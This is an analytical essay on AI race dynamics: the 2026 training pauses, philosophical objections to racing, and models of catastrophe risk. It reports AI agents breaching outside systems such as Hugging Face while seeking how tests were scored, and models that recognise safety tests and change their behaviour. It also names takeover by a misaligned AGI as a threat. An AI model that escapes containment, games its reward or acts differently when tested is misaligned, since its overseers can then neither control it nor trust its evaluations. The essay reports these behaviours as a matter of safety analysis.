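In February the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Within seven months, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped some of their training without waiting for competitors to agree.

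OpenAI acted first, pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, Axios reported on 18 August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

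In late September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause, covering "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

No competitor visibly overtook OpenAI or Anthropic because of this. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after its August hold ended, and on 7 September the model tied for first place on the Artificial Analysis index with an Anthropic model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, before OpenAI announced the broad pause, so that model's lead on the index at the end of September is weak evidence that Anthropic gained from OpenAI's troubles. The two companies still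 held the top five places on 27 October, and by mid-November OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2.

Anthropic has since delayed a more important step, the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed this stage from November to January. He wrote that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing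 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also stopped general releases of new advanced models.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay could use up almost half its lead. Against a Chinese developer 6 to 12 months behind, it would use up between about an eighth and a quarter. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that smaller-scale research continued during the delay, so the actual loss should be a little smaller.

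Google did not slow down noticeably. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. The proposal suggests agreement about the danger, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to a matching delay.

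There are reasons to be suspicious of the six-week delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical personal blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody outside will see the training start. Anthropic had also listed its shares eleven days before the essay, and they rose about 7 percent on the morning of the news, though index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may not be the reason. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because its share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

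### Why a short pause says little about a long one

These events are some evidence against the view that a frontier company cannot slow down alone. They also give some support to Karnofsky's view that a company can act responsibly without a binding promise, since Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months before it delayed its next model. But he had also predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, and whether a six-week delay is significant is a matter of judgment.

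The pauses of 2026 could not show what happens when a careful developer gives up first place, because they were all short enough for a developer with a lead of a few months to stay ahead. Suppose a leader is three months ahead of a rival moving at the same speed. The leader would still be about eleven weeks ahead after a two-week pause and about seven weeks ahead after a six-week pause, but it would be nine months behind after a one-year pause.

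They were also partial, because both companies kept selling their existing models and released new ones in September. They therefore kept their income and probably most of their customers. In a long halt, investors might lose patience and researchers might leave for companies that were still training. Rivals would also have time to react, for example by raising money to exploit the gap.

Any ground a company loses by pausing takes a while to appear in the rankings. A model released in October had finished most of its training before then, so the autumn rankings mainly reflect work the companies did before or between the pauses. A delay to pretraining that ends in January 2027 can't affect rankings from October 2026. When the rankings change, it will be hard to tell how much of the change a pause caused, because nobody can observe how far ahead the company would have been without it.

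Anthropic provides one longer example. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June, and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. This is the company's own estimate, and holding back a finished model is easier than stopping research. Still, if Amodei is right, Anthropic lost much of its advantage in those four months but remained among the leading developers.

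The safety benefit is no easier to measure. Six weeks may be plenty of time to make model weights harder to steal, but the people most worried about superintelligence want much longer. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and policy plans, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States doesn't have a lead that long, so *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) concludes that the country probably needs an international agreement. Lifland wants it to pause quickly and try to negotiate one.

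Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. Even Lifland would resume development if negotiations failed because China was determined to race, but "as slowly as possible without losing to China". So they disagree mainly about how hard to try for a pause before falling back on staying ahead.

### When "someone else would do it" is an excuse

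Even if a careful developer can't stop its rivals, that alone doesn't justify joining them. Arms dealers have long defended their trade by saying that somebody worse would take their place, and philosophers have written a good deal about this defense.

In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and a family to support. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only consequences matter, George should clearly take the job, since his family will have an income and the weapons will be developed more slowly.

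Williams objected that this answer requires George to set aside his opposition to these weapons, one of the commitments around which he has built his life, because of what a stranger would do. He held that people have a special responsibility for their own actions and can't simply trade those actions against the ones they might prevent. Some AI researchers who refuse to work for frontier companies could give the same reason, even if they accept that someone else will take the job.

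The careful developer resembles George, but George keeps the enthusiast out by taking the laboratory's only vacancy, and starting a new AI company doesn't keep anyone out. It is closer to opening a second weapons laboratory and promising to run it responsibly. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, OpenAI carried on, and the world gained another frontier developer.

This changes the calculation even for someone who cares only about consequences. George should accept the job if the harm he would do is less than the harm the enthusiast would do multiplied by the chance that the enthusiast gets the job if George refuses. So if George would do 60 percent as much harm as the enthusiast, he should accept only if he is more than 60 percent sure that the enthusiast would otherwise get the job. If George works in a second laboratory instead, the enthusiast is at work either way, so George has to reduce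 the enthusiast's harm by more than the harm he adds himself. A careful AI company might manage this by inventing safety methods that its rivals adopt, but it might also fail by making them hurry.

Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 paper called "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch, and each bandit eats one bowl. The following week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers still go hungry, but now no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them. Glover thought it absurd that dividing up the raid this way could make it acceptable. Likewise, an engineer who brings a dangerous model forward by a day can't excuse herself by saying that one day makes no difference, if a few hundred colleagues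 are each doing the same.

Being one small contributor is different from being replaceable, and Glover was more willing to excuse people when the same thing really would happen without them. But he warned that people who use this excuse tend to overlook their effect on others. One person's refusal may encourage someone else to refuse, and each person who takes part makes it look more normal.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that excused them, neither would have done anything wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if that act alone makes no difference.

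He thought "someone else would do it" was sometimes a good reason to do something more useful. In another of his examples, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. A fifth person is ready to step in, and one of the four could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. She should go, because the fifth person can take her place. A safety researcher whose post at a frontier company would go to an equally careful person might reason the same way and work somewhere else.

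The excuse is strongest when someone else is very likely to act, would do at least as much harm, and would do it for reasons unconnected with the person making the excuse. George's enthusiast meets these conditions, but AI companies meet them less well because each is part of the reason the others keep going.

Suppose five developers would each stop if the other four did, but each continues because it expects the others to. Each can truthfully say, "If I stop, someone else will build it," but only because the other four are acting on the same reasoning. The five as a group don't have this excuse, because if they all stopped, nobody would be left to build it. If a sixth developer would continue regardless, the five have a partial excuse, and its strength depends on how far behind the sixth is. If the sixth needs five years to catch up, its existence is a poor reason for the others to refuse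 to wait six months.

Developers also can't all be the careful one that ought to win. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy, but the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, condemned Anthropic in November for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If each of the five believes it is more careful than the rest, at least four are wrong, and all five will keep building.

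A developer that keeps building advanced AI only because others would build it anyway has no reason to oppose a rule that stops everyone. Williams and Freund made a similar argument to Anthropic in March, writing that its own logic required it to push harder for regulation. By November, Amodei was asking Congress to limit the pace of AI development.

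## The case that being first does not help a developer who cannot build it safely

A lead is only useful to a developer who knows how to turn it into a safer AI. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the careful developer's system may kill everyone too, and finishing first would only make that happen sooner. People who take this view often agree that a careless rival could win the race, but they deny that this is a reason to hurry.

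### "Not being graded on a curve"

Yudkowsky gave an early version of this reply in his 2008 essay about his own mistakes. He had noticed that other AGI researchers could easily imagine a rival beating them, or their investors' money running out, but found it much harder to imagine making a mistake that killed six billion people.

Yudkowsky came to understand that he was "not being graded on a curve". On a curve, the best student gets a good mark even if the whole class did badly, but the most careful AGI project in the world could still build something fatal.

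Legg objected in the comments that a team which insisted on safety would finish too late to matter. Yudkowsky answered that the problem was "pass-fail" and that the standard was the same however much time anyone had. He thought researchers had to stop watching their rivals before they could see what the problem required. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, told Legg that there was no point in finishing faster unless he knew that his plan led to a good outcome.

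This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks Friendly AI researchers should drop their research and build an AGI quickly. The researchers would give up their chance of a safe design and gain only first place. However, the argument doesn't show that they will finish in time. If a careless rival switches on a fatal AI while they are two years from a safe design, their work will have achieved nothing, as Legg feared.

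Yudkowsky had a reason to hope that careless projects would be slow. He told a commenter called Yvain that anyone above a certain level of intelligence would see the danger of building an AGI without solving safety and stop, as he had, while the rest would waste years on vague ideas. Somebody replied that intelligent people may just be more willing to risk other people's lives, as oil executives seem to be, and that institutions can push decent people into taking risks. So far the reply looks closer to the truth, since Amodei and Altman both run companies that build advanced AI while saying it is dangerous enough to justify slowing down.

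Nesov conceded that if doom were 99.9 percent likely anyway, he would use any design that he knew had a 1 percent chance of working. But he didn't think last-minute safety measures could provide even that chance. He compared the problem to finding a 150-bit key. Someone who knows the first 100 bits and then discovers ten more still has about a trillion possibilities left, so the extra ten are almost useless. Legg thought some attention to safety could make death probable rather than almost certain. The case for racing depends on how much a partial solution improves the odds.

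### What winning is worth

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is *r* if the careful developer finishes first and *R* if the careless one does. The chance is then lower by *R* − *r* if the careful developer finishes first.

| | Careful developer (*r*) | Careless developer (*R*) | Value of winning (*R* − *r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care makes a large difference | 5% | 50% | 45 percentage points |
| Care makes a small difference | 45% | 50% | 5 percentage points |

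The careless developer is equally dangerous in both rows, but winning is worth nine times as much in the first row. People who argue for racing usually focus on how bad it would be if the other side won, which concerns *R*, but they also need an argument about *r*.

Hurrying doesn't guarantee finishing first either. If it raises the careful developer's chance from 50 to 70 percent and the developer's AI stays as safe as before, the overall chance of a catastrophe falls by 9 percentage points in the first row (0.2 × 45) and by 1 point in the second (0.2 × 5).

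But a developer in a hurry will probably skip some precautions, which raises *r*. Hurrying stops being worthwhile when the new value, *r*′, is so high that

0.7*r*′ + 0.3*R* = 0.5*r* + 0.5*R*.

In the first row this happens when *r*′ reaches about 18 percent, so the developer's risk could more than triple and racing would still do some good. In the second row it happens at about 46.4 percent. A developer that starts at 45 percent can therefore become only slightly more careless before racing stops doing any good, and it may not be able to estimate its own risk anywhere near that precisely.

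In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the more extreme view that *r* and *R* are both close to 100 percent for a superintelligence built with anything like current methods. They say developers train AI systems rather than design them, and can't reliably choose what the systems will want. The "anyone" in their title includes careful developers. If they are right, *R* − *r* is close to zero and nobody has a reason to race. They therefore call for a halt everywhere.

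Rendall and colleagues cite the book but are less certain. They quote a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. Someone who is unsure whether *r* is 5 percent or 95 percent should also be unsure whether to race.

### If survival is not the only thing at stake

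The formula *R* − *r* treats every future without a catastrophe as equally good, and many people who want to race would reject that. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) describes conversations with friends who thought racing could be worthwhile even if it would probably end in death. Her friends said that if people did survive, the whole future would depend on the winner's values.

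Suppose a future run by the rival is worth half as much as one run by the careful developer. With *r* at 45 percent and *R* at 50 percent, a win by the careful developer has an expected value of 0.55, and a win by the rival has an expected value of 0.25 (half of 0.50). Winning is then worth 0.30 to the careful developer, six times the 0.05 that comes from safety alone. Treasury Secretary Bessent's fear of a Chinese victory could rest on a similar difference in how much the two futures are worth.

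Grace doubted that the difference in values would be so large. She suggested that foreign developers who succeeded at alignment would have about as good a chance as anyone of using a vast intelligence to create something like a utopia. Her friends weren't persuaded. But even on their assumptions, winning is worth less as the risk of catastrophe rises. If both developers have a 95 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, winning is worth only 0.025.

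### Why a rival's haste is weak evidence

Grace used simple games to show how the risk of catastrophe changes an arms race. In the ordinary version, a side loses one unit by building weapons, and takes ten from the other if it builds alone. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does, though both would prefer not to be in this position.

Her "safety-or-suicide race" adds a 50 percent chance that, if anyone builds, both sides lose ten units. One side's average results are then as follows:

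| | Rival builds | Rival doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Don't build | −10 | 0 |

Each side now does best by copying the other, building if the rival builds and holding back if the rival holds back. With these payoffs, that is true when the chance of catastrophe is between 45 and 90 percent. Whatever the rival does, building is the better choice below that range and holding back is the better choice above it.

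Grace says she made the numbers up, and that human extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of building an AI. The 45 and 90 percent thresholds are therefore not estimates. Her game also assumes that both sides' AIs are equally dangerous, so nobody gains by being the more careful builder. The game still shows that two sides can want the same prize and have no reason to race for it. But they need to talk, because a side that holds back while its rival builds gets the worst result in the table.

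Racing to build advanced AI may be a mistake even if, as people sometimes argue, companies and countries are obviously all doing it. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares them to cities that are each dragging a giant wooden horse through the gates before their enemies can do the same. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city can't tell which from its neighbour's hurry. Grace wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that the winner of the AI race might be advanced AI itself.

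### Dangers that a careful winner would still face

Even a developer that is very good at alignment may not have a low *r*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five ways in which advanced AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- A misaligned AGI takes control.
- A person or group uses an obedient AGI to dominate everyone else.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
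- Rapid changes weaken one part of society after another until the whole collapses.
- People gradually hand over power to AI systems because anyone who refuses falls behind.

Better alignment directly prevents only the first of these, though it may help with some of the others.

This reduces the value of winning. Suppose the careful developer has a 5 percent chance of losing control of its AI and the careless one has a 50 percent chance, and suppose the other four dangers add an independent 30 percent chance of catastrophe whoever wins. Then *r* is about 34 percent (1 − 0.95 × 0.70) and *R* is 65 percent (1 − 0.50 × 0.70). The careful developer's victory lowers the risk by about 32 percentage points, instead of the 45 it would without the other dangers. That is still a large benefit, so the list alone doesn't refute the case for racing, but it makes the case weaker than it would seem from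 comparing the developers' alignment skills.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that racing damages the safety work that is supposed to make winning worthwhile. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. Much safety research tests whether a system is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer who can't risk stopping when a system fails. New laws and treaties also take time, and buying more chips doesn't speed up that process.

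Supporters of racing reply that slower AI development could also slow alignment research, because researchers need advanced systems to study and may need AI assistants to help. The two philosophers accept that this may be true of technical work, but they don't think it is true of the political problems on their list, such as persuading the loser of a race not to start a war.

They present their conclusion as a table of payoffs for two countries. Only the order of the numbers is meant seriously:

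| | Rival races | Rival doesn't race |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 1 | 3 |
| Don't race | 0 | 5 |

Both countries do best if neither races, but if the rival is racing, racing still scores higher in the table, by 1 to 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They point out that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, which could make it better to hold back even then. But they mainly argue that no one can be certain of this. Racing makes a rival more likely to race, and a country that holds back can still negotiate with its rival or threaten it.

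Someone who believes that a careless rival will go ahead whatever anyone else does can therefore accept nearly everything in the paper and keep racing. The paper needs to show that this belief is false, and its best evidence is that governments weren't behaving as if a race had begun. In 2025, governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. This evidence can't rule out that either country would start racing later.

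### The triple risk

In October 2026 the same two philosophers and the political scientist Matthew Rendall applied the case to American policy. They warn that a country racing for superintelligence could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of its own AI. Getting further ahead reduces only the first risk. It may increase the second, because a rival that expects to fall permanently behind has more reason to attack while it still can. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

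They don't think such a war is likely in every case. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely risky. But they argue that a careful country can win a race and still be worse off than it would have been without one.

Rendall and his co-authors also criticise Aschenbrenner's plan to build up a lead and use part of it for alignment work. A lead makes people safer only if the leader slows down to use it. Aschenbrenner assumed that the American government would want to slow down, but they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned. He also assumed that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack. He feared a permanent foreign dictatorship, but an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help an American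 dictator.

A government afraid of losing might accept a very high *r*. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. Such officials might still believe they were the careful side. If they accepted a 30 percent risk because they expected the rival to accept 40, their victory would reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, much less than most people have in mind when they say the careful side must win.

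### What the incidents of 2026 reveal about *r* and *R*

Nobody can measure *r* or *R* directly before someone builds an AGI, and expert surveys don't help much. According to Grace, the median machine learning researcher in the surveys available in 2022 gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI would destroy humanity, but that estimate covers AI as a whole and doesn't show how much the danger depends on who builds it. Failures in current systems provide some indirect evidence.

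In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reached real computer systems without permission. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Rendall and colleagues cite METR's report as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. At the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

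These incidents are good evidence that *r* isn't close to zero with present methods. Anthropic and OpenAI employ many safety researchers, yet both companies failed to keep their models inside a test. A developer that can't reliably contain a model in 2026 shouldn't assume it will be able to contain a much more capable one. The incidents also weaken the idea that carelessness is mainly a problem at other developers' laboratories.

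But they can't provide a value for *r*, because none of these systems was a superintelligence and none of the incidents was a catastrophe in the sense that matters here. Developers may also learn from small failures. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after these breaches, and an embarrassing accident this year could prevent a much worse one later.

The incidents are an even poorer guide to which developers are safer. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents in a year. One monitors its systems closely and publishes eight of the incidents, while the other notices three and publishes two. The more careful company will appear four times as dangerous. Companies also run different numbers of agents and give them different tests, and more capable models can do more damage when something goes wrong. A developer that has never reported an incident may have good safeguards, or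 may not have looked for incidents.

### What the safety ratings can show

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of independent experts assessed nine companies on matters such as risk assessment, governance and existential safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66 points (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C).

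At the bottom, xAI scored 0.65 and DeepSeek 0.47, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Both failed, and so did the last-placed company, Mistral of France. The best companies therefore take noticeably more care than the worst, at least in the ways a panel can see.

The ratings don't follow national borders. The three failing companies are American, Chinese and European. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba ranked between two American ones, Meta in fourth place and xAI in seventh. If xAI built advanced AI first, the winner would be American but, by these ratings, less careful than Z.ai or Alibaba.

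Nobody knows how to convert the scores into estimates of risk. Anthropic scored more than five times as many points as DeepSeek, but that doesn't mean its AI is five times less likely to cause a catastrophe. eWeek warns that the scores don't certify how safely any model behaves. They combine technical risk assessment with governance and transparency, so a company can improve its grade by publishing more, even if its models stay the same. Part of the gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek may therefore reflect how much each company publishes.

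Grades can also change quickly. Meta was sixth in the previous edition and xAI was fourth. A developer that ranks well in July may not be the more careful one when somebody builds AGI. The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, as described in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

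The existential safety grades are the most relevant to *r*, because they cover whether a company has a plan for controlling a superintelligence. Fortune (2025) reported that every company got a D or an F in this category in the December 2025 edition. If no company has an adequate plan, the differences in their overall grades may matter little when one of them builds a superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute isn't neutral, since it wants its index to put pressure on companies. But even if it grades too harshly, it could still rank the companies correctly.

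### If alignment is moderately hard

Defenders of racing can accept that the problem is pass-fail and still think it matters who wins. If two students score 55 and 45 on an exam with a pass mark of 50, a small difference in preparation decides who passes. Yudkowsky's reply is decisive only if the standard for safety is far above what either developer can reach.

Suppose a careless developer will do three months of safety work before it switches on its AGI, and a careful one will do nine. Nobody knows how many months are needed. For the table, suppose also that every value in the given range is equally likely, and that any developer that does too little safety work causes a catastrophe.

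| Safety work needed | Careful developer fails (*r*) | Careless developer fails (*R*) | Value of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 months | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 0 to 12 months | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| 0 to 120 months | 92.5% | 97.5% | 5 points |

The careful developer does six extra months of work in every row, but that work makes a large difference only in the middle one. If alignment is easy, both developers succeed. If it is likely to take many years, both will probably fail, and Nesov's 150-bit key is a good comparison. If it is moderately hard, the extra six months prevent a catastrophe half the time. Someone who thinks alignment is moderately hard can reasonably conclude that the modest differences in the safety ratings are worth fighting for.

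It is unclear which row is closest to the truth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that nobody can have decisive evidence about how hard alignment is until sufficiently capable systems exist. Many researchers think that safety research is progressing more slowly than AI capabilities, which is a reason to worry about the bottom row but doesn't rule out the middle one. If we assign some probability to each of the three rows, winning has some value, but less than the 50 points in the middle row.

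Even in that row, the careful developer has to do its nine months of work. If it skips five of them to stay ahead, it does only one month more work than its careless rival, and the value of winning falls from 50 points to about 8.

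## The case that safety research helps whoever builds first

A safety researcher doesn't have to build AGI to make it safer. If a careless developer builds it first but uses a method that a careful researcher published, the researcher's work still lowers the risk. Legg's advice to maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI therefore makes sense even for someone who expects another developer to build it.

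This reply is an argument against premise 3, the claim that safety research won't reach the careless developer. It is even stronger if premise 2 is also false and the first AGI doesn't determine everything that follows.

### How research could reach a careless developer

Inventing a safety method can take years, but copying a published one is much quicker. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Most companies that make chatbots now use RLHF or something similar, whether or not they care about alignment, because it makes models better at following instructions.

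Safety methods also take time to apply, and a developer who cares little about safety won't spend much time on them. If it will accept at most a week's delay, it won't use a method that takes a month, even one that would cut its risk by 20 percentage points, but a five-day method that cuts the risk by 5 points might help. So a researcher who makes an existing method faster to apply may do more good than one who invents a more effective but slower one.

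Safety work that uses computing power is also a greater burden on a developer that is short of it. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, several people there argued that American chip restrictions leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for testing. They may be right, though Chinese companies would want the restrictions lifted anyway.

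Safety research can help by warning a rival away from a dangerous plan, even if it offers no better one. Yudkowsky recalls arguing with an AGI researcher who strongly believed in evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to programs and keep the ones that score best. He more or less convinced the man that finding the right way to score them wouldn't make an AI Friendly. The man was horrified that he had "almost destroyed the world". This is one anecdote, told by the person who did the persuading.

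### An expected-value calculation

Whether safety work is worthwhile depends on who is likely to win and how much the work would help each side. As before, *R* is the chance of a catastrophe if the careless developer finishes first, and *r* is the chance if the careful one does. The calculation needs four more quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the careless developer finishes first if nobody does the safety work.
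- *a* is how much the work lowers the risk if the careful developer wins.
- *b* is how much it lowers the risk if the careless developer wins.
- *d* is how much the work raises *p* by slowing the careful developer down.

Without the work, the overall risk is

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

With the work, the careless developer wins with probability *p* + *d*, and each developer is safer than before. The overall risk is now

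(*p* + *d*)(*R* − *b*) + (1 − *p* − *d*)(*r* − *a*).

Collecting the terms that contain *d* turns this into

*p*(*R* − *b*) + (1 − *p*)(*r* − *a*) + *d*[(*R* − *b*) − (*r* − *a*)].

Subtracting this from the risk without the work gives the benefit:

*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a* − *d*[(*R* − *b*) − (*r* − *a*)].

The term *pb* is the careless developer's original chance of winning multiplied by the benefit of making it safer. The next term, (1 − *p*)*a*, is the same product for the careful developer. The last term is the harm from the delay. With probability *d*, the careful developer loses a race it would have won, and the risk is then *R* − *b* instead of *r* − *a*.

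Suppose the careless developer will probably win and the work helps it only slightly, with the invented values *p* = 0.9, *R* = 0.5, *r* = 0.4, *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.05.

| | Chance the careless developer wins | Risk if it does | Risk if the careful developer wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safety work | 90% | 50% | 40% | 49% |
| With the safety work | 95% | 45% | 10% | 43.25% |

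The work lowers the risk by 5.75 percentage points. Helping the careless developer lowers it by 4.5 points and helping the careful one lowers it by 3, while the delay raises it by 1.75. The careful developer benefits six times as much from the work, but the careless one is so much more likely to win that its smaller improvement reduces the overall risk more.

With these numbers, the work would be worthwhile even if it guaranteed that the careless developer won, because the risk would then be 45 percent instead of 49.

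If the careless developer ignores the research, *b* is zero and the benefit shrinks to 0.03 − 0.4*d*. The work then does harm only if *d* exceeds 0.075, which would cut the careful developer's chance of winning from 10 percent to less than 2.5 percent. With *d* at 0.05, the work still lowers the risk by one percentage point. Safety research that delays nobody is useless only if *b* is zero and either the careless developer is certain to win or the research doesn't help the careful one either.

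The delay also depends on who does the work. A university researcher who publishes a new test probably doesn't slow the careful developer, unless she would otherwise have worked there. A company that moves a hundred engineers from building models to checking them may slow itself down a lot. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay asked how much Friendliness research a project needed before going full speed ahead would have a better expected result than doing more research. Under the formula, the project should stop its research when another month would add more risk through *d* than it would remove through *a* and *b*.

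### What has spread between developers

Nobody can measure *b* for a system that doesn't exist yet. But if safety practices already spread from careful developers to less careful ones, that is some reason to think *b* is above zero.

Written safety policies like Anthropic's spread quickly at first. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish one, and four more joined later. By 2025, companies including Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada had published theirs.

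The spread to China was much weaker. In 2025 AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published safety framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Publishing a framework also doesn't guarantee that a company will act on it. The institute's reviewers wrote that xAI had no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to its decisions about releasing models.

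Methods for testing AI seem to have spread more successfully than safety promises. According to AI Frontiers, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab worked with the safety organisation Concordia AI on a risk framework and published test results that built on the best practice abroad. This shows that the knowledge reached China, but a research laboratory's report doesn't show that commercial developers use it.

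In *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, Chow cites an unnamed person who said that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for serious dangers. Chinese companies don't announce such results, so counting publications probably understates how much testing they do. A single anonymous source can't establish how thorough DeepSeek's tests were or whether it acted on them.

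Outsiders can also test a model even if its developer isn't interested in doing so. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* (2025), Concordia AI's monitoring platform covers 15 developers worldwide, including DeepSeek, and looks at cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. A small company called Neo Research ran tests designed for Western models on Chinese ones and found that some of the Chinese models recognise a test and adjust their behaviour, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. That is useful to know, but it also means that a careless developer who copies these tests may get false confidence from the results.

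Some safeguards have improved. The British government's AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards on one as on the other. But safeguards vary between models, and the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining several layers of protection so that a single failure does less damage. Skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get through about half the time.

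Chinese developers have also adopted some safeguards, though unevenly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that thirteen Chinese companies have signed safety commitments on AI agents. But when a state-linked Chinese think tank tested coding models, it found that most lacked sufficient protection against use in cyberattacks. The same think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

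Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported more activity in autumn 2026. In September it covered a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In October it covered DeepSeek's work to reduce reward hacking (finding unintended ways to earn reward) by agents, a new safety department at ByteDance, and limits on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi. But in May, Concordia AI had concluded from its monitoring that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

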